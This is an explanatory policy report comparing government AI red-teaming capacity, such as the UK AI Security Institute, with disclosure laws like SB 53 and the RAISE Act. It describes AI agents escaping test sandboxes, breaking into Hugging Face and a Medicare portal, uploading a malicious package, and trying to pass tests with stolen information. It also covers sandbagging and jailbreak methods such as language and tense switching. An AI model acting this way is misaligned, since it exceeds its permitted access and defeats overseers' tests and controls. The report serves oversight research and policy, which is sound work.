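# Government capacity to test AI systems adversarially, compared with required company disclosure

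## What adversarial testing is, and two ways a government can learn from it

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, cause harm or break its own rules, to find weaknesses before others do. Companies that build AI do this to their own products. Governments have taken an interest since 2023 because the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have become useful for activities that affect national security, such as attacking computer networks and misusing biology.

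A government can find out how dangerous or fragile an AI model is by employing people to test it, or by passing a law that makes the developer report its own tests, which is called mandated disclosure. Testing takes skilled staff, computing power and access to the model. Mandated disclosure takes legal authority and officials who can tell a thorough report from a superficial one.

### Safeguards, capability and elicitation

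Imagine a chatbot named Wren that answers questions, writes computer code, and can run commands on a computer if a customer connects it to one. Wren has three safeguards. Its developer has trained it to refuse requests for help with crime, a separate program filters out answers that look dangerous, and staff monitor for accounts that keep asking for such help.

A tester now asks Wren for code that would break into a hospital's patient records, and Wren refuses. The tester claims to run security at the hospital, then asks in a language that is rare in Wren's training data, then rewords the request in the past tense, as if asking about a historical crime. Switching languages and switching tenses have both worked on real models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research for policymakers. If either works on Wren, the tester has found a jailbreak, which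 is an attack that gets an answer the safeguards should have stopped.

A capability evaluation tests whether Wren could break into the hospital's network at all, whether or not it would normally agree to try. Because refusals would hide what Wren can do, the tester would like a reduced-safeguard version, a copy with some or all of its safeguards removed, to run on a simulated network. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. If anyone can jailbreak Wren but it writes useless attack code, the developer is embarrassed, whereas if Wren refuses nearly everyone but could take over a hospital's network in an hour, it becomes a serious hazard once somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the model.

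How far Wren gets on the simulated network depends partly on how well the tester sets it up. Drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, listed the usual techniques in July 2025 in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A tester can write prompts that push the model to split a task into steps, give it access to a command line or the internet, or generate many answers and keep the best. The tester can also build a scaffold, a program around the model that has it revise its work over many rounds. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used in training, so typing one question into Wren and recording the reply reveals very little about the best it can do.

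Nobody has a firm rule for how much elicitation is enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers aim for as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. They add that elicitation can always be improved further, which leaves no clear point at which to stop.

People often use "red teaming" to mean both attacking safeguards and measuring ability. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 for people from universities, government and companies. In its write-up, CSET (2025) called the distinction between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear. This is partly due to the term's history. In American war games, a "red team" played the enemy against a "blue team", and computer security borrowed the term for exercises in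 which skilled hackers try to get into a particular network. That goal is much clearer than what it means to "break" a chatbot. Jailbreakers and capability testers can also look alike, since both may spend the day typing prompts. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an earlier CSET piece, linked the narrowing of the term to publicity about the expert "red teams" that tested OpenAI's GPT-4, and to an event at the hacker convention DEF CON where attendees attacked chatbots through prompts alone.

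The workshop's participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute this. The participants also acknowledged that the field has no best practices for red teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) shows that exercises called red teaming vary widely in their purpose, which is often vague, and in what they examine, who takes part, what resources they have, and which decisions they inform. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most current efforts look for flaws in a single model and neglect the larger system around it. Testing Wren alone would miss a failure that arises only when Wren exchanges data with a search engine or a customer's other software.

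Because of this confusion, if Wren's developer announces that it has "red-teamed" Wren for hacking, a reader cannot tell whether staff tried to talk Wren past its refusals or measured what Wren can do to a network. As a partial remedy, CSET suggests that testers who target the safeguards also run a version of the model without them and compare the two.

### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack on Wren proves that it has a weakness, but a failed one shows only that this tester, with these tools, did not find one in the time available. CSET therefore advises treating red-teaming results as a snapshot under specific conditions and never as an assurance of safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites earlier work in which bugs often went undetected, especially when red teams had limited access or resources. The team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack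 rounds and the model's tools can all change the result.

Adversarial testing is limited by the testers' skill and time. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, experts attacked the safeguards of two models released six months apart. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about the misuse of biology. They needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick for one model, but more than 7 hours and an attack they had to invent for the other. A team that spent only an afternoon on the tougher model would have reported that its safeguards held, yet AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The tougher safeguards still offer some protection, since AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours. A failed attack is more informative when the tester also reports how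 many hours were spent and how expert the attackers were.

Computing power matters just as much in capability evaluations. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and a tester normally caps how many a model may use on each task. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, AISI raised the cap and found that scores rose. About 8 per cent of the tasks in its hacking suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the longest hacking task that a model could finish 80 per cent of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled human would need. For one recent model, that figure rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones most like a real attack. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the reported number is a lower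 bound on the model's capability.

More computing does not help on every task. On HealthBench, which tests models on healthcare questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual computing budget. According to AISI, this is because extra computing helps when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, but does little when feedback is weak or missing. Failing a medical question is therefore better evidence that a model lacks the ability than failing to break into a network is.

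The tester's tools have a similar effect. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold and prompts around one leading model, without changing the model itself. Its success rate on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points over their previous best set-up. The improved scaffold also reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

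Access is a separate obstacle. A tester who has only the public version of Wren and asks it to attack a simulated hospital may get a refusal, which doesn't show whether Wren could carry out the attack. Even with good access, a test can end before the model reaches the skill it was built to measure. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, had failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on operational technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. The model had stalled in the network's ordinary IT sections, so AISI rightly concluded that the failure does not necessarily show the model to be bad at attacking industrial systems.

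A model may also underperform strategically, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when prompted to, but as of December 2025 it had not detected any doing so intentionally during its testing runs.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability score as a lower bound on what the model can do, and proposes that developers publish it as one, along with the conditions of elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those conditions, a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The same applies to government testers. If a ministry tested Wren for an hour on a small budget and declared it harmless, it would make the same mistake as a developer who treats a low score as the limit of what a model can do.

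### What the developer knows

Wren's developer knows what went into the training data, what went wrong during development and how the internal tests came out. Companies keep much of such information private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for some legitimate reasons, including protecting intellectual property and the model's security. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any they offer the public. Outsiders can't make up for the missing information by building a model like Wren, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

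The developer also has reasons to make Wren look safe. It can lose market share to a less cautious competitor if it spends extra weeks testing, and if Wren helps somebody attack a hospital, the patients bear much of the harm. It could make Wren look safe without writing anything false, by testing Wren's hacking with a small token budget and a crude scaffold and publishing the low score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A developer that hopes to sell Wren to security firms may instead want a high hacking score.

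This is hard to fix from outside because the company with the most to gain from stopping tests early is often the one best able to take them further. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on how to regulate frontier AI, says AI companies have significant advantages in evaluation, particularly in elicitation, and gives this as a reason why governments will find it difficult to specify test methods.

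### Four arrangements

Outsiders can learn about Wren through four arrangements, which overlap in practice.

Under self-testing with voluntary publication, the developer tests Wren and describes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer has full access to the model and knows it best, but it also decides what to leave out of the card.

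Mandated disclosure legally requires the developer to publish its tests, risk assessments or incidents, or to report them to a government. This can reveal facts that no test of the finished Wren would uncover, such as an accident during training. But the developer still designs and runs the tests, so unless the law also governs the testing, the tests may be weak and the report uninformative.

An outside nonprofit or company can test Wren if the developer agrees, as the nonprofit METR does with real models. Brundage and colleagues write that deeper access usually depends on a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

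Government staff can also do the testing. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, and its access depended on the developers' cooperation.

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who runs it | Who sees the raw results | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing with voluntary publication | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Mandated disclosure | Developer, within any rules the law sets | Developer | Developer; officials or the public see the required report | Developer; a regulator, if the law gives it powers |
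| Outside nonprofit or commercial testing | Outside tester, within the contract | Outside tester | Outside tester, and whoever else the contract names | Developer |
| Testing by government staff | Government testers, within the access they have | Government testers | Government testers, and the developer if they share them | Developer; government, if the law gives it powers |

Government testers who find something alarming in Wren may have no power to act on it. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that AISI is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the public and company assessments differ. AISI itself said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI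 development* (October 2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. A regulator that relies on disclosure may have the power to punish a false report on Wren but no staff who have ever run the model.

"Public" testing can mean testing by a government, as with AISI, or testing open to members of the public. *Reality Check* (2025) uses "public red teaming" in the second sense, for exercises in which ordinary people try out an AI system under controlled or contest conditions to complement the experts. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces these open exercises partly to military and computer security, and partly to how technology companies have enlisted their own users to look for problems. A hundred volunteers at a convention might find failures in Wren that no specialist thought of, but they would not have the reduced-safeguard version or weeks to spend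 on a simulated hospital. "Public testing capacity" refers to government testing, and means the staff, tools, computing power, access and authority that let a state test AI systems itself.

People disagree about how much of that capacity governments should build and how far they can rely on what companies report. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants the US government's testing centre, which he helped to establish, to publish its own evaluations of frontier models. He rejects a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that the leading developers would fund and that would test models they volunteered up to thirty days before release, because it would leave the measuring to the institutions being measured. Brundage and colleagues are just as wary of companies "checking their own homework", but they would build up a profession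 of private auditors with deep access, so that nobody has to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. The British MPs think the state needs both legal powers of access to models and compulsory incident reports. One argument for disclosure is that visiting testers cannot learn what happened inside the company during training by prompting the model. The case for public testing depends on whether governments can get the people, the money and the access. Taylor says the small American team of 2023 needed to work inside and alongside the leading developers, but had "neither the funding nor the access to do it".

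## Laws that require companies to report their own tests

A government that lacks the funding and access to test models can still require developers to disclose what they already know. The United States first did this by executive order in 2023. President Trump revoked that order, and California and New York have since passed disclosure laws. Only California's was in force in December 2026.

### Executive Order 14110

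Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. A federal standards agency was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any red teaming they had done on certain subjects, including biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model's ability to copy itself.

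In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. A company would notify the bureau every quarter and then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer such a survey risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

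In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), two researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, put the rule's total burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. They write that none of those companies objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the reports' content and frequency and stressed that the government had to keep them secure. Some conservatives objected to the use of the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the government eventually abandoned the rule without finalizing it.

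Officials reading these reports could have compared companies' results and sent follow-up questions. But the rule gave the bureau no access to the models, so an official who doubted a low hacking score could not have rerun the test. The rule also set no minimum amount of testing, so the developer of Wren, the imaginary chatbot, could have complied fully by reporting a low score from a weak test.

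### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, lists the main risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks that a model carries out by itself, and a model evading human control. These developers must review their frameworks every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

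SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and describe how outsiders were involved. It can put this information in a system card, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) points out, so SB 53 largely makes compulsory what the leading companies were already doing. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about the frameworks, and add that the state laws require far less detail than the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

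Other reports go to the state, not the public. Every three months, large developers must send a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response. All frontier developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

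The California statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer whose model attacked a hospital could comply in half a page. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so journalists can't obtain them by request. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

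The state attorney general enforces SB 53. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so the attorney general can take action against a developer that lies about such risk in a system card.

Officials and members of the public can readily check whether a developer has published the required documents and whether a release followed the developer's own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model in breach of the company's own safety commitments, which OpenAI disputed (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Checking whether a test result is true is much harder. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services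 a model to run, so the office would have to rely on the developer's records or on an employee who came forward. Winter and Bullock note that the law's whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risk.

California may soon stop relying on disclosure alone. In September 2026, after AI agents broke into outside computer systems that summer, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also signed SB 813, which Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks* describes as a framework for independent assessments of AI systems. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework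 is getting even stronger* (2026) set out his office's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely follows California's but adds provisions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 no company had to report anything under it.

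As in California, the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to file ownership information and other disclosures with the state, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. When Hochul first signed the act, her office said the maximum penalty was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

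New York's more important departure is that it lets one regulator write rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking and enforcement powers for the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A new office in the department will write the rules. If its authority extends that far, the office could require companies to report the token budget and scaffold used to produce every capability score, which would help officials tell a weak test from a strong one. The act still doesn't give officials access to models so they can run their own tests.

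| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies training models above a computing threshold | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| What they report | Training plans, security measures, red-team results | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Risk framework, ownership and other disclosures, incidents |
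| To whom | Commerce Department | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; Department of Financial Services |
| By when | Every quarter, under the proposed rule | At release; every three months for internal use; 15 days or 24 hours for incidents | 72 hours for incidents |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 or a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
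| What officials can check | One company's reports against another's | Published documents against the developer's own framework | The same, plus whatever the new rules add |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### What officials need to make use of a disclosure

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined whether governments had the technology and staff to regulate AI through disclosure, registration, licensing or auditing. Disclosure looks the easiest. Officials don't have to understand how a language model works, because they can order a company to share everything "relevant" or "material" and leave it to collect the information. Disclosure also requires less political agreement. For example, legislators who disagree about whether the police should use facial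 recognition may still agree that the police should disclose when they use it.

For disclosures to be useful, officials need to know what to ask for, which is hard without expertise in AI or some knowledge of what the companies are building. The companies may reply that the answers are trade secrets. Catching false statements or omissions in what they do hand over takes auditors or whistleblowers. A government that wants useful disclosures therefore still needs many of the experts that a disclosure law seemed to make unnecessary. Guha and colleagues accept that a government can skip the checking, but they question whether unreliable disclosures are of any use.

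AI disclosures have been compared to the nutrition labels on food. American regulators gave up random sampling of food products, and in 1994 Congress's audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The federal government's attempt to list its own uses of AI also went badly. A 2020 executive order told agencies to publish inventories, and at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial scanning it used on travellers until academics pointed this out. These agencies were reporting to their own government and had no product to sell, so a developer with a commercial interest in what it reports could well do worse.

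Some disclosure laws work. Public companies in the United States must publish their finances, and Guha and colleagues cite the argument that this works because analysts interpret the figures and shareholders sue over false ones. They also cite a study in which hedge funds changed their internal governance once they had to report, which made the reports more accurate. Watchdog groups and academics can read the system cards for frontier AI, but there is no equivalent of the shareholder who has lost money and can sue.

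Guha and colleagues urge policymakers to build up AI expertise in the public sector, but they do not recommend that the government test models itself. They recommend audits by independent third parties and adverse-event reporting, in which an agency collects reports of things that have gone wrong, as American regulators do for drugs. They chose these because the two would let government learn about risks and verify companies' claims "without drastically increasing its capacity", in the words of their policy brief for Stanford HAI, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). They concede that AI auditing is in its infancy, and suggest an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the accountants of listed companies.

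Their case for audits follows from their argument, since an auditor with access can check what a company reports. Incident reporting fits that argument less well, because an incident report is itself a disclosure. The government still has to know what to ask for when it defines an incident, and it still has to find out whether the company left anything out.

### Building capacity while collecting reports

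Winter and Bullock argue that because it is hard to predict what future AI systems will do, rules written too early may address the wrong dangers and be hard to change. But a government that waits for a clear danger will start too late, because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. They would therefore avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the government's ability to regulate later. That includes writing the US testing centre into law, funding it, expanding its mandate, and hiring more top experts than current laws require.

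Winter and Bullock don't intend testing to replace disclosure, and reporting duties are the first policy on their list. They want developers to publish whatever outsiders can usefully analyse and to send more sensitive details in confidence to a federal agency. Independent or government auditors would then check whether a company's safety policy is good enough and whether the company follows it. They would leave confidential reporting to the federal government because states generally lack the capacity to process such reports securely and use them. Their reasoning counts against sending assessments of unreleased AI models to an emergency-management office in California.

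Winter and Bullock also expect officials to learn from handling reports, whereas Guha and colleagues stress the expertise officials need before a report is much use to them. Winter and Bullock's view is plausible, because an official who has read eight quarterly reports from each of five companies will probably notice when a company leaves something out of its ninth. The rule under Executive Order 14110 did not last long enough to show how much officials would have learned from it.

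The estimate that reporting takes one email every few months is fair, but only because the companies were already testing their models.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Disclosure is cheap, and it can also cover events that outside testers cannot see. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The owner of a hacked system might have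 noticed the intrusion, but only Anthropic could explain that it came from a misconfigured test and what the models had been told.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most from May or June, *Fortune* reported that month. California sued OpenAI in November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two figures may not count the same kind of event, and the larger one comes from OpenAI's opponent in court. If they are comparable, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of its cases.

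Even a state with subpoena powers has had difficulty getting the rest. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. He is suing under the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance. Other states have also had to demand answers from the company, including Pennsylvania, whose attorney general joined a coalition to do so, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

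Disclosure also depends on what the developer notices. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. A company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report, and more time to report them, because SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery. A company's public account can also make its monitoring look better than it is. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report led the nonprofit METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

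The Australian government waited much longer than Hugging Face to learn of a breach. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Government testing of the model might have shown that it could break into such a portal, but would not have revealed the breach itself. None of the three American measures would have ensured a prompt warning either. The federal rule was no longer in force, New York's act had not taken effect, and SB 53 requires companies to report to California but not to the victim.

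### Whether the state definitions cover these incidents

California might not have received a report about any of these events. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), also from the Institute for Law and AI, examines whether the state laws required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident in the same words, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The attack caused no such harm, so only the fourth category, for models that deceive their developers, could apply.

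To fall into that category, a model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack clearly met all of these conditions. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. This may count as deception, but they may also have simply used every means available, and the public evidence did not show whether they had tried to hide their actions. The increased risk of catastrophe was the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

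*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a July 2026 report by the public broadcaster KQED, says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to provoke a real attack on another company. Their reading is closer to the wording of the law, but it makes little practical difference if the incident fails the other conditions.

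By the same reasoning, Anthropic's four incidents look even less likely to qualify. If they injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, they could qualify only under the deception category, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The Medicare breach would be hard to count for the same reason if its effects were as minor as the prime minister said. SB 53 would probably have allowed both companies to stay silent, so the public learned what it did from them in 2026 more through voluntary publication and victims who spoke up than through the law.

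Arnold and Llerena object that the definition makes deception a condition for reporting, because a company or an official often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone until somebody has investigated, and the report might be what starts the investigation. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. More generally, they would base the duty to report on whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for instance because it reveals an unexpected ability in hacking or biology.

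Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain much more. To judge the Hugging Face attack, an official would need to know how hard the test environment was to escape from, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. SB 53 requires almost none of this information. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies write detailed reporting rules and investigate serious cases. To keep costs down, companies could report most events periodically and send a brief notice first when still dealing with an emergency.

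A badly designed reporting duty can also discourage testing. If a company has to report only the risk assessments it does, and no law sets a minimum for them, it can reduce its exposure by doing fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 is open to this problem because its quarterly summaries cover "any" assessment of internal use. However, a developer that publishes a framework promising such assessments would find it harder to skip them.

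In August 2026, a month after the attack and a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI proposed that the California law also require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who warned that the cost could protect established developers from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. Guha and colleagues raise the same concern about disclosure laws in general. Whatever OpenAI's motives, required monitoring would address a weakness in incident reporting, because a developer can't report an escape it never detected.

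Even with better reports, governments will need staff who can process the information and probably outside auditors to help establish the facts, Arnold and Llerena write. They warn that if the information stays with a state agency that has little authority, society takes on the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. They criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments, and they expect the federal government to take the lead when national security is at stake. They point American policymakers to the UK government's AI Security Institute for trusted expertise on what the models can do.

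## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which Arnold and Llerena recommend to American policymakers, is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test leading AI models before and after release, and tell developers, officials and ministers what they find. They have done this since 2023 without any legal power to make a company hand over a model.

### From taskforce to institute

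In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. In May 2026 he told *The New York Times* that the pace of AI development had surprised even them (the interview also ran in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*). His government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in the summer of 2023. By 7 September, when it was 11 weeks old, the Taskforce had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, according to updates on the AI Security Institute's website.

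In November 2023 Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release. In May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and announced an office in San Francisco, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than issues such as bias or free speech. Some of its later work fits that focus. In mid-2025 it described how it was tracking criminal uses of AI, and in early 2026 it published a way to measure how much chatbots help with fraud and cybercrime.

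The new name changed AISI's emphasis more than its testing, and the institute kept its older concern that a model might act against the wishes of the people running it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament in 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. AISI has since tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it still studies how chatbots sway political opinions.

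### Staff, money and computing

The most recent figures come from the AI Security Institute's website and from *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment advertisement for its red team.

| Resource | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | June 2026 |
| Pay for red-team researchers | £65,000 to £145,000 a year, plus pension | July 2026 |
| Budget | £66 million per financial year | June 2026 |
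| Computing | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing | June 2026 |

Press reports give a much larger budget. The Star's article puts the government's backing at £360 million, without naming a period, and compares it with the roughly $10 million that AISI's American counterpart was to receive in 2026. The £360 million can't be an annual figure, since it equals almost five and a half years of funding at £66 million a year. AISI was also less than three years old in May 2026, so at that rate it would have received under £200 million. The larger figure probably includes money promised for future years, which would fit AISI's mention of "long-term resourcing commitments". AISI's annual funding was nearly nine times the American centre's, not the 48 times that the article's two figures imply.

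AISI's budget may have grown since June. On 24 October 2026, a few days before its annual budget, the government announced plans to spend more on AI safety (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UK Pledges More Funding to Guard Against AI Risks*, 2026). The annual budget provided another £500 million, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes as money for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, without giving AISI's share.

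Sources also differ on staff numbers. The newspaper reported roughly 100 employees in total, while AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The newspaper may have counted only the researchers.

AISI pays well by civil service standards but badly compared with AI companies. A researcher at the top of the advertised scale earns £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". Many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. If 100 researchers all earned the top rate, their salaries and pension contributions would come to about £17 million a year, or a quarter of AISI's £66 million budget. AISI could apparently afford to pay its best people more, so the pay scale may restrict its hiring more than the total budget does.

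Recruits must pass a criminal record check and basic security vetting, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for counter-terrorism clearance. It may be able to hire people of any nationality, which helps because much of the field's talent is abroad. Xander Davies, who leads the red team's work on safeguards, is a 25-year-old American from Harvard.

The computing resources in the table belong to national facilities that AISI shares with other researchers. Priority access still matters a great deal because models' scores on AISI's hacking tests depend heavily on the computing budget.

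### How a pre-release test works

Wren's developer could agree to let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test a new version before release. Leading companies accepted the idea of such tests at Bletchley Park in 2023, and AISI has since made arrangements with individual firms. According to its list of publications, these include voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange from 20 May 2026 in which a minister told the House of Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models.

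The developer then supplies a version of Wren, which may not be the one that customers get. In November 2025, for example, AISI reported tests on a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A developer can keep training a model or adjusting its filters after taking a snapshot, so AISI's results may not fully apply to the released version. For capability evaluations, AISI would also want a version with reduced safeguards.

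Several teams can work on Wren. The red team has three groups, according to its recruitment advertisement. The misuse group tries to get past the safeguards and builds automated tools to do so. The alignment group looks for signs that Wren would deceive its developer, sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the developer's control. The control group works with companies on the monitoring and restrictions meant to prevent harm even if a model misbehaves. Other staff test models' skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, or study how AI influences people.

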